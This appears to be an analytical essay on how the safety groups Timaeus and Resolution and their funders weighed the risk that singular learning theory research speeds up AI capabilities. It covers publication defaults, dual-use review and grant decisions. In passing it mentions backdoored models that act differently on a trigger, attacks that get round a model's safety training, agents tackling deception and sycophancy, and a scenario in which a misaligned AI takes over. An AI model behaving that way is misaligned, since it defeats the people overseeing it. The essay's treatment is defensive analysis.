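In both years, someone was supposed to review each case. A default matters when the reviewers are busy or can't agree. Suppose a team finishes ten papers and is sure that seven are harmless and one is dangerous, but is divided over the other two. The team would release nine papers if its default were to publish and seven if its default were to withhold. Most of the mistakes would probably also be among borderline papers like these two.

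The proposal gave each new project a target conference, with deadlines running from early 2025 to September 2025, but it gave no dates for the risk assessments. A check just before a submission deadline puts researchers in a difficult position, because they have already spent months on the work. Many people could also know a paper's central idea before the finished paper reached a reviewer, because Timaeus worked largely through online seminars and a public chat server, and published lists of project ideas and open problems for others to take up.

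Timaeus did not explain why it changed the default. The confidential assessment may have been reassuring, or the team may have decided that its tools were too weak to help developers much, which later published experiments mostly support. Whatever the assessment found, Timaeus was also under ordinary pressure to publish research. It advertised for a research lead with a strong publication record, who would oversee papers for major conferences and journals. A young organisation needs papers to attract such people and to show donors what they have paid for, and its academic collaborators need them for their careers.

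### What a developer could pick up

By 2026 a developer who wanted to try SLT had a good deal of public material to start from.

| Released | When | What a developer could take from it |
|---|---|---|
| The devinterp software package | By February 2024 | Code for the team's measurement techniques, with documentation and introductory notebooks |
| Papers on stages of training | 2023 to 2026 | Ways to detect when a structure forms |
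| Bayesian influence functions | 2025 | A way to estimate how one training example affects others |
| *Compressibility Measures Complexity* | 2025 | Evidence that links the LLC to how far a model can be compressed |
| *Patterning* | 2026 | A procedure for choosing data that encourage or suppress a structure |

The work on influence functions and patterning comes closest to changing how people train models, and it is among Timaeus's latest. In 2023 the team called the risk low for the next year and said it was less sure about what came after. Both methods belong to that later period, when Timaeus had already made publication its default. The team therefore relaxed its rule as its work moved closer to what developers do. This doesn't show that publishing was a mistake, since neither method has yet made training cheaper in a published test.

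The package makes it easier to start estimating the LLC than a paper does, because it comes with a working example. Readers of a paper still have to write a sampler and find settings that work. Timaeus can decide case by case whether to release its own results, but it cannot control what other people do with the package or whether they publish, and it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

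The same openness has helped safety research. In 2024 Timaeus proposed a way to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, but it never built the detector. In the August 2026 final report, Hoogland wrote that someone else had independently proposed and completed a similar project using Bayesian influence functions, with successful results. If Timaeus had kept the influence functions confidential, that project would probably have happened later or not at all.

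People who use a public tool for safety usually publish what they find, while a company that uses it to improve its data mixture has good reason not to. The published uses of an open tool will therefore tend to look better than its actual effects, and we can infer little from one successful backdoor detector about how many private uses there were.

By February 2024 Timaeus had also given talks at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, three of the companies with the most to gain from better training. The update does not specify which teams attended or what the speakers presented. If the speakers kept to the results Timaeus had by then, they presented publicly available measurements on small networks and revealed no secrets. The talks may still have drawn attention to a theory that hardly anyone at a large developer would otherwise have studied.

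In late 2024, in AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland said that Timaeus wanted to scale its tools up to frontier models as quickly as possible. He described its outreach, which included talks of this kind, as preparation to "hand off techniques to the labs", as well as to policymakers and other decision-makers, at some future date. It is hard to see how else the research could make the most powerful models safer, since the companies train them. But a company that receives a method for its safety team can also give it to the people who choose its training data. The interview does not cover what conditions, if any, Timaeus would attach to sharing its techniques.

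Hoogland later suggested in a public talk that a deep understanding of SLT could eventually allow precise control over an AI system's capabilities and values, much as materials scientists design substances with particular properties. A safety researcher might use that control to remove capabilities rather than increase them. But a developer who heard the talk would also have learned what the theory might be good for, which is roughly what the team had declined to discuss in 2023.

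"Singular psychometrics", a project Timaeus worked on with the AI Security Institute, is the only unpublished project with a public explanation of why it wasn't published. The researchers hoped to use measures such as the LLC to distinguish models that reach the same benchmark score in different ways, for example by memorising the answers or by learning a general skill. They expected to finish by the end of March 2025. In the final report, Hoogland wrote that they never published the project because other researchers had independently taken up some of its key ideas, which reduced its value. One was the importance of item response theory, a statistical method for estimating people's abilities and the difficulty of test questions from the same set of answers. Some of the remaining work went into *Compressibility Measures Complexity*.

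Hoogland cited no capability risk, and a search found no other result that Timaeus withheld for that reason. It may have withheld some without saying so, since announcing that a dangerous result exists can reveal something about it.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

A written assessment of capability risk lists the ideas that its authors least want a developer to read. If the team had found, for example, that a certain measurement early in training can be used to choose which data a model should see next, a developer who read this would know what to try and could skip a long search through ideas that don't work. A team that stays silent can also still publish later, which is a good reason to wait when nobody knows how large a capability gain might be.

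Waiting to publish achieves less if others would soon have the same idea. Within about a year and a half of the planned completion date for the singular psychometrics project, outsiders had come up with enough of its ideas that it was no longer worth publishing. This is a single case, and it concerned testing models rather than training them. But if developers would find a way to improve training just as quickly, a small group that kept quiet would delay them by a year or so. That delay could still be worthwhile if someone used the time to make the method safer.

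Because of the secrecy, nobody outside can check the judgement that the risk was quite low. The people who made it were asking for money to do the research and had built their plans around it. They knew the theory better than almost anyone else and may well have been right, but knowing the mathematics is different from knowing what would save a company money. An engineer who has worked on large training runs might dismiss a route to faster AI progress that worries a mathematician, or notice one that the mathematician has missed. Timaeus said it was seeking advice, so it may have consulted such engineers, but it did not say whom it asked or what they thought.

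An outside check would be most useful for the routes to faster AI capabilities that are most dangerous to publish. Naming an obvious route does little harm, because developers can think of it themselves. Secrecy matters most for surprising routes, whose importance the team could also easily misjudge.

Timaeus could reduce this conflict by disclosing more about its procedure without describing any route to harm. It had good reason to keep its ideas about harm confidential, but much less reason to say so little about its procedure. It could have announced that it had finished the assessment, and said how many people took part and whether any came from outside. It could have let an independent expert read the assessment in confidence and publish only an opinion on whether the conclusion was reasonable. It could also report each year how many projects it had reviewed and how many it had delayed.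 An annual total would reveal less than a notice that the team had withheld a paper on training data, which would point developers to that topic.

### Dual-use review at Resolution

Resolution adopted the most open rule so far when it launched in June 2026. It wrote that its default would be "to publish openly and at a fast pace, subject to dual-use review", which is a check before publication on whether a result could do harm as well as good. It said this openness would make work with other groups more fruitful.

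Later that month Irving discussed publication with Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that Resolution would try to publish and get the balance right, since someone else might use one of its ideas to solve the problem. He did not describe the review. The launch post does not say who carries it out, what would cause work to fail it, or whether it covers software and talks as well as papers. A search found no description elsewhere, though Resolution may well have an unpublished written procedure.

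Research directors will have substantial autonomy over their own areas and will report to Irving, so it matters who reviews the papers. A director reviewing their own team's work will usually want it published. A reviewer from another area would be more detached but might not understand the work as well. Someone would also have to settle disagreements, and Irving, who leads the research, has his own interest in seeing it published.

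Biologists and medical publishers have faced similar questions for longer. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, the report of a September 2025 meeting with publishers and editors, covers author declarations, expert review and ways to escalate difficult cases. For a paper like *Patterning*, the authors could write down how someone might use the method to train a stronger model. A specialist in large-scale training with no stake in the paper could then read it, and doubtful cases could go to someone with the power to delay publication.

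The WHO report also warns about alternative publication routes, which let researchers bypass a journal's checks. AI researchers normally publish this way, posting papers, code and forum essays themselves, often months before a journal or conference has considered them. Resolution's review will therefore often be the last check before a result becomes public.

The wording has also changed from capability risk, Timaeus's term in 2024, to dual use, Resolution's term. A method that raises the scaling exponent clearly poses a capability risk, but someone who associates dual use with weapons or cyberattacks might not apply the term to a method that only made chatbots cheaper. Resolution probably means the term to cover such methods, given how worried its founders are about the pace of AI progress, but a public definition would settle the question.

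Part of Irving's own plans would be hard for any such review to judge. One of Resolution's main interests is scalable oversight, in which AI models help people supervise other models on tasks that people cannot judge alone. He told 80,000 Hours that AI companies are already developing such methods by trial and error, and that this will help them push models somewhat past human ability. He fears they will pick methods that stop working at that point. Resolution hopes to find out which methods keep working and tell the companies to try those at scale.

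A method that reliably rewards correct answers to questions humans can't judge would make a model both more trustworthy and more capable. The reviewers will have to compare the size of the two effects, because blocking everything that could improve capabilities would prevent Resolution from publishing some of its most important work, and allowing everything with a safety benefit would let nearly everything through.

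Results that show a method failing are probably easier to approve for publication. Irving wants Resolution to celebrate failures as much as successes, since proof that alignment is hard could persuade people to slow down. But he also pointed out that knowing about an obstacle can help researchers find a working algorithm faster, because they know what it has to overcome. If that algorithm would also make models more capable, the negative result is useful to AI developers too.

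### Automating the research and sharing the tools

Resolution intends to have AI systems do a large part of its research. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it will spend money on AI usage for semi-automated reasoning and on chips for small and medium-sized experiments, with "no large training runs!". Resolution is therefore not planning to build a frontier model. Any risk its automation adds will come from the results it produces and from who else can use the tools.

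Much of the work on these tools will be mundane, as Resolution says in its launch post, such as instructions for existing coding agents, tools that let a model check its work against a model from another family, and good testing practices. These would help with almost any research done on computers, including capabilities research. But the large AI companies already have strong automation of their own, so better instructions from a non-profit would add little.

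A more ambitious part of the plan is to teach AI models research taste, the judgement scientists use to decide which theorem to prove or which experiment to run. Resolution wants to collect data from experts as they exercise this judgement. Companies may find such data harder to get than coding tools. An AI system that learned to pick promising research questions in alignment theory would probably also be better at picking them in machine learning generally, and a developer could use it for either.

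The two kinds of automation overlap more in some types of work than in others. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes experiments, conceptual research and the direct work of making a particular AI system more aligned. He expects automated capabilities researchers to be able to do a lot of the experimental work in alignment. The reverse should also hold, because an agent that can design and run an experiment on how data affect a model's honesty can also run one on how data affect its programming ability.

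*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) demonstrated this kind of loop at Anthropic's fellowship programme. AI agents searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip and tried to improve its scores on safety benchmarks. They worked on ten types of failure, including deception and sycophancy, and the agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The agents also had to preserve most of the model's general ability, so the loop already included a measure of capabilities, and a developer who rewarded the agents for raising it would have an automated capabilities researcher.

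Irving's account of why alignment is harder to automate suggests that shared tools could help capabilities more. Companies can measure capabilities and correct their mistakes, while what people learn about good behaviour from today's models may not apply to much more capable ones. He imagined superintelligent models that each have a 20% chance of failing in capability and a 20% chance of failing in alignment. Out of five such models, one on average would perform poorly, and the developer would replace it. But the chance that none of the five fails in alignment is about 33%, and in Irving's example a single alignment failure means that the AI takes over the world.

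Resolution's answer is to rely more on theory, where AI can check proofs automatically and people need less judgement to tell real progress from apparent progress. This could shift the balance back towards safety, since companies do very little theory of this kind. It also means that Resolution could add most to what companies already have by building tools that automate theory. Such tools would also let developers use SLT without hiring scarce mathematicians. The benefit to safety is uncertain as well. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists the prospect of speeding up research with AI among the team's reasons for joining, but expresses uncertainty about how much this will help.

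Automation will also add to the work of dual-use review. If agents helped staff finish 20 results a week and each careful review took one person two working days, Resolution would need eight full-time reviewers, out of a planned staff of 40 to 80. It could give some of the reviewing to AI systems, but it would then depend on their judgement about which results are dangerous, and Resolution says AI models still have worse judgement than the best human researchers. It could also review only the results that someone flags, which would save time but miss dangers nobody has thought of.

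Resolution hopes to share its automation infrastructure with sibling organisations where possible, which would let small safety groups do much more with the people they have. But it concedes in its launch post that it is unclear how sharing would fit with the security that AI companies may demand before they let outsiders use their most advanced models. Resolution is hiring for that security. *Security Engineer, Research Infrastructure (EOI)*, a listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board under the organisation's earlier name, is for someone to help secure its cloud systems and automated research workflows.

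Good security makes theft less likely, but it does not control what legitimate users do with the tools. Each organisation that receives them will have its own publication rule and may have no dual-use review. Resolution could make a review a condition of access, or share the checking tools and withhold the data on research taste. The launch post does not specify which parts Resolution would share or on what terms.

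## How funders judged the work

Timaeus started with about $143,000 from four donors in August 2023. Three years later, the organisation it merged into received $160 million. Several donors published their reasons for giving, which were mostly the people, the novelty of the idea and the value of early funding. A search found only one donor who publicly discussed whether singular learning theory could speed up AI capabilities, and he did so when funding a much smaller project.

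| Year | Funder | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Adam Gleave, through Manifund | A researcher reviewing the SLT literature | $10,530 |
| 2023 | Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch, through Manifund | The future Timaeus team | $142,000 to $143,200 |
| 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Timaeus | $455,000 or $500,000 |
| 2024 | Donors on Manifund | Timaeus | $80,680 |
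| 2025 | Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | Timaeus | $2 million and $1.5 million |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Resolution | $160 million |

The sources differ slightly on two of these sums. Timaeus reported its first grant as $142,000 when it launched, while Richardson's 2025 review for Manifund, *What makes a good "regrant"?*, put it at $143,200. Richardson put the SFF grant at $500,000, but Manifund (2026) put it at $455,000, so the higher figure may be rounded.

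The table leaves out three funders because no separate figures were found for them. In 2024, Timaeus reported receiving $800,000 since October 2023 from Manifund, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and AISTOF, another AI safety fund. The AI Security Institute gave it money later.

### The donor who named the risk

Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR.AI, paid Matthew Farrugia-Roberts for six weeks to write a literature review of SLT. The proposal, Farrugia-Roberts's *Introductory resources for Singular Learning Theory*, warns that a better understanding of AI systems could make training more efficient, so developers might build more powerful systems sooner without a matching improvement in alignment. It applies the same warning to interpretability and the science of deep learning in general, but concludes that the benefits seem to outweigh the risks. Farrugia-Roberts later called the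 text Gleave's write-up, so the warning was probably Gleave's own.

Gleave argued in a comment that engineers who want strong guarantees need some theory, even an approximate one, while trial and error is often enough for a system that only has to work most of the time. Understanding should therefore help people who want reliable systems more than people who want capable ones. But he wrote that it "does accelerate both", which leaves "a non-trivial backfire risk". Murfet made much the same argument the following year.

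Gleave was less sure that SLT would work. He compared it with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of very wide networks that had been fashionable a year earlier, and wrote that such grand theories rarely live up to their promise. SLT had also existed for decades before machine learning researchers took much interest, which he thought was a reason for caution. He funded the work because enough people were excited about it and the sum was small, and said explicitly that he was not endorsing the theory.

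These doubts are a good reason to keep a grant small, but they don't help determine whether the work's benefits outweigh the risk of speeding up AI capabilities. If SLT has only a one in ten chance of explaining neural networks, the expected benefit and harm both shrink tenfold, so their ratio stays the same.

Farrugia-Roberts never finished the review and called the project a failure. He spent part of the six weeks replicating an experiment on in-context learning, which became the starting point for the paper on stages of training by Hoogland, Wang and colleagues. He also taught other researchers to speed up their experiments with free chips from Google. Gleave had weighed the risk of an introduction to existing theory, but his money helped pay for new research on how networks develop. A funder who assesses only the proposal can easily miss such a change.

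### Why the first donors backed Timaeus

Manifund gives experts, called regrantors, a budget to spend on projects of their choice. Its form asks how a project could do active harm, and regrantors write up their main reservations about the project. Manifund publishes these write-ups, so its donors left a fuller record than the other funders did.

The four funders who backed Hoogland's team in 2023 had read, or could have read, that the research might accelerate capabilities and that the team would not say how. Their money was also meant to pay for the confidential risk assessment, so in a sense they did respond to the danger.

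Kidd gave $20,000. He co-directs MATS, a mentorship programme for safety researchers, where Hoogland had impressed him. He hoped the research would eventually help people predict and steer dangerous capabilities such as deception. He also thought it could help physicists and mathematicians move into AI safety and build up the field in Australia, where Murfet worked. Larger funders were slow, and the team needed money within a week to hire another research assistant.

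Kidd was concerned that Hoogland was young to run an organisation, that Murfet was new to safety research, and that the University of Melbourne might be an unsuitable home for the work. He also admitted that he still didn't fully understand the research direction after reading the posts and watching the talks. He did not mention the risk of speeding up AI capabilities.

Yet Kidd raised the capabilities risk elsewhere. His Manifund profile lists "a good safety/capabilities trade-off" among the things he looks for, by which he means research that makes AI safer without being commercially useful in the near term. When he later funded Catalyze Impact, an incubator for safety organisations, he warned that it might help projects that contribute disproportionately to capabilities, and advised it to find a board adviser experienced in judging dual-use research. The same advice would have suited Timaeus.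 Kidd may have thought SLT too far from practical use for Timaeus to need such an adviser, or he may have thought more about the risk by the time he wrote about Catalyze.

Abramovitch, who manages a cryptocurrency fund, gave $10,000 to take the project past a threshold of $125,000. He liked the low cost per researcher and the prospect of bringing Murfet into the field. He wrote that he was "not equipped to judge" whether SLT had merit, but that if it did, people could apply a lot of existing knowledge from physics and chemistry. He also did not know where the team would take the research if it succeeded, and thought they had not worked this out yet.

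That last reservation is close to the question of acceleration, because the harm from a successful theory depends largely on what people do with it. Abramovitch did not draw the connection, though he knew that other funders worried about acceleration. In a comment on Apollo Research, another safety organisation, he guessed that large donors might be holding back for fear of seeding an "AI accelerator". He may think such fears are overdone, since his profile says that too many people in effective altruism, the charitable movement behind much of this funding, exaggerate possible harms and become too cautious.

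Hubinger and Weinberg gave the remaining $113,200, most of it from Hubinger. According to Manifund, Hubinger also commented publicly, and his comments and Kidd's probably helped Timaeus raise money from SFF. A search found neither Hubinger's comments nor Weinberg's, so it is unclear whether Hubinger, the largest of the first donors, said anything about acceleration.

### Funders who were also advisers

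Hubinger mentored Hoogland at MATS before funding him. By October 2023, two months after the grant, Timaeus had named Hubinger as one of its two advisers. According to Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting*, the other donors, Weinberg and Kidd, added money because of Hubinger's funding and endorsement. Kidd cited that endorsement in his comment.

The support of four donors is therefore much weaker evidence than four independent endorsements would be. If each independent endorsement tripled the odds that a project is good, four would raise the odds 81-fold. If two of the donors were only following Hubinger, two independent judgements would remain, and the odds would rise ninefold. Even that estimate may be too high, because Abramovitch said he could not judge the theory.

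Manifund sees a tie like Hubinger's as an advantage. Richardson calls Hubinger's knowledge of Hoogland the "sweet spot" for this kind of funding, since a mentor knows things about a researcher that other donors cannot find out. That is a good argument about talent, but the tie has mixed effects on judging acceleration risk. An adviser can hear about unpublished ideas and could have read the confidential assessment, which no outsider could. However, he has also spent time helping the organisation succeed and probably found the research promising to begin with. Nobody has said publicly whether Hubinger saw the assessment.

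The donors differed on what counted as a conflict of interest. Kidd did not think his link with Hoogland was one. In his comment on Catalyze, however, he listed a similar link as a conflict, explaining that funders may judge MATS by what its alumni achieve. By that reasoning, MATS also stood to gain if Timaeus did well. Abramovitch disclosed that he might hire Stan van Wingerden, a founder of Timaeus, as a consultant.

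Gleave disclosed the most about his ties to Timaeus. When he commented on its funding request in 2024, he was an informal adviser who met team members about once a month. Hoogland also worked from a shared office run by FAR.AI, which might earn a little rent if Timaeus expanded. Gleave said that he was not on Timaeus's board and that nobody there reported to him. Austin Chen, who approved the grant for Manifund, replied that conflicts of interest are generally acceptable if donors disclose them.

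None of this suggests that anyone acted improperly. Few people in 2023 understood both SLT and AI safety, and most of them knew each other. Disclosure gives readers a reason to discount a judgement, but the donors had no independent opinion on acceleration to consult.

### The request that fell short

In 2024 Timaeus asked for $670,000 to apply its tools to safety problems over eight months. Most of the money was for salaries, $55,000 was for compute, and $160,000 was for extra staff and compute to speed up the work. It raised $80,680, about 12% of the request.

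Gleave, one of the donors, praised how quickly Timaeus had assembled a strong team. He also gave it some credit for popularizing the study of networks during training, and noted that the research group EleutherAI was now doing similar work. But he had not had time to evaluate the research in depth and asked others not to defer to him. He repeated his doubts about elegant theories that turn out to explain little, and expected the team to change course if SLT proved to be one of them.

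This time he did not mention the backfire risk, although he had more reason to consider it, since Timaeus was asking for over sixty times what the literature review had cost and planned to work on models with billions of parameters. He may have felt that he had already made the point, or that Timaeus's promise to assess each project separately was enough.

There is no sign that fear of acceleration kept other donors away, but people who decline to give on Manifund seldom explain why. The shortfall still affected the balance between safety and capabilities, because all four proposed projects were about safety. They included detecting hidden backdoors and studying attacks that get round a model's safety training. Hoogland wrote in August 2026 that the team did not try to complete all of them, partly for lack of money. A funder who wants SLT to help safety more than capabilities can pay for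 applications like these, which may do more good than attaching a warning to a general grant.

### Institutional funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) decides on grants by combining numbers that funders and advisers (called recommenders) enter into a shared system. Its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, from the round before the one that funded Timaeus, explains that the system tends to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, even if others are not. A recommender who objects to a grant can have it marked with an asterisk, though nobody did in that round.

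Letting the most enthusiastic evaluator decide what gets funded is a sensible way to find unusual projects, most of which can do little harm if they fail. It works less well for research that could be harmful if it succeeds. If ten people judge a project independently and each has a 10% chance of badly underestimating the danger, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them does. The most enthusiastic person will often be the one who made that mistake. Donors who can each fund a project alone, as on Manifund, have the same problem.

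The AI Security Institute had closer ties to the work than any other funder. It paid for *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, which some of its staff co-wrote, and researchers from its alignment team later helped form Resolution. The institute's staff were well placed to judge the risk of acceleration, perhaps better than the Manifund donors, but no published assessment by them has turned up, nor any by SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund or AISTOF.

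### How Manifund measured success

Manifund has reviewed its first grant to Timaeus several times and counted it among its best each time. Richardson stressed that Manifund's regrantors were the first to fund the team, though not the largest funders, and that this let Timaeus start months earlier. He found the agenda novel and well thought out, and important if its strongest claims were true, though he acknowledged having only a shallow understanding of the research. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, another version of the review, he adds that two respected safety researchers, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, had endorsed the agenda.

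Richardson did not discuss whether the Timaeus grant might speed up capabilities, but in the same review he criticised another grant because it might. Leopold Aschenbrenner had given $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for a new benchmark. Richardson argued that developers now need good reward signals for reinforcement learning and that a new benchmark might provide them. He thought faster capabilities progress made a global catastrophe more likely, but noted that others disagree.

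It was reasonable to worry more about the benchmark than about SLT, because developers would know immediately how to use the benchmark, while SLT had no such direct use. Richardson also complained that Epoch's proposal was too confidential for anyone to judge the danger, but the same is true of the Timaeus proposal. He counted Timaeus's talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind as a success, without asking what else those companies might do with the theory.

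In 2026 Manifund tried to estimate the grant's value by treating Timaeus like a start-up. It credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million. Dividing this by the $599,700 that Manifund says Timaeus raised in 2023 gives a 53-fold return. At that rate, the original $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regrantors had ever had available to spend.

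The result depends on some generous choices. Part of the $160 million is conditional, and counting only the guaranteed $108 million lowers the return to 36-fold. The original grant would then be worth about $5.15 million, just short of the entire budget. But Manifund thought roughly half of Resolution's founders came from Timaeus, and a 50% share of the full grant would raise the return to 133-fold.

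The bigger problem is that the calculation measures how much money people later gave, which is a poor guide to whether the research did any good. If SLT helped a developer train a dangerous model sooner, the calculated return would still be 53-fold. The size of the later grants is also not an independent check on the first donors' judgement. Hoogland told Richardson that Manifund's public support probably played a significant role in securing money from SFF and others.

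### The $160 million grant

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is more than a thousand times the size of the first grant to Timaeus, and Manifund calls it the foundation's largest ever for AI safety. Resolution announced that $108 million is a base sum and that the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much compute it needs. The foundation confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation, which is quick for such a sum, though it already knew part of the team from its two grants to Timaeus in 2025.

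The stated purpose is to bring rigorous alignment research closer to an equal footing with the large AI companies. Resolution believes that superintelligence may arrive within a few years and that academic research is too slow to keep up. A funder who agrees will see delay as the main danger and accept some risk of acceleration, because developers are moving fast anyway and safety research is furthest behind.

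The announcement includes no condition about acceleration. The conditions it lists release more money as Resolution grows, so they give Resolution no financial reason to withhold anything. However, Resolution had already promised a dual-use review before publication, which may have satisfied the foundation. The foundation may also have set terms that neither side has published.

Coefficient Giving is currently Resolution's only funder, which gives it more influence over the organisation than any earlier donor had over Timaeus. That may change, because Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources and expects a great deal of new money for AI safety from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Donors who made their fortunes at AI companies may care deeply about safety but also hold shares that gain value when training gets cheaper.

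The base sum includes a small budget for grants to other researchers, so Resolution will soon be a funder too. It will have to decide whether to ask applicants about acceleration and how much of its reasoning to publish.

### What the lack of statements means

Apart from a few sentences by Gleave, we found no funder's assessment of how much this agenda might speed up AI, and no published funding condition about it. How much we can infer from this varies between funders. Kidd and Abramovitch listed their reservations about a proposal that mentioned this risk, but did not include the risk among them. They had probably thought about it at least briefly, and evidently did not consider it important enough to write down.

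The institutions' silence is weaker evidence, because they often decide in private. Manifund advises people whose grants are unsuitable for publication to approach the Long-Term Future Fund, SFF or Open Philanthropy. These institutions may also have had the same reasons as Timaeus to keep an assessment confidential.

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, publicly addressed the acceleration risk of a different set of grants, which funded research on what language models can do. It surveyed people about that risk, and one respondent said that even generic interpretability research was only probably net positive. No comparable survey about SLT has turned up, but the foundation could run one when it decides whether to give Resolution the remaining $52 million.
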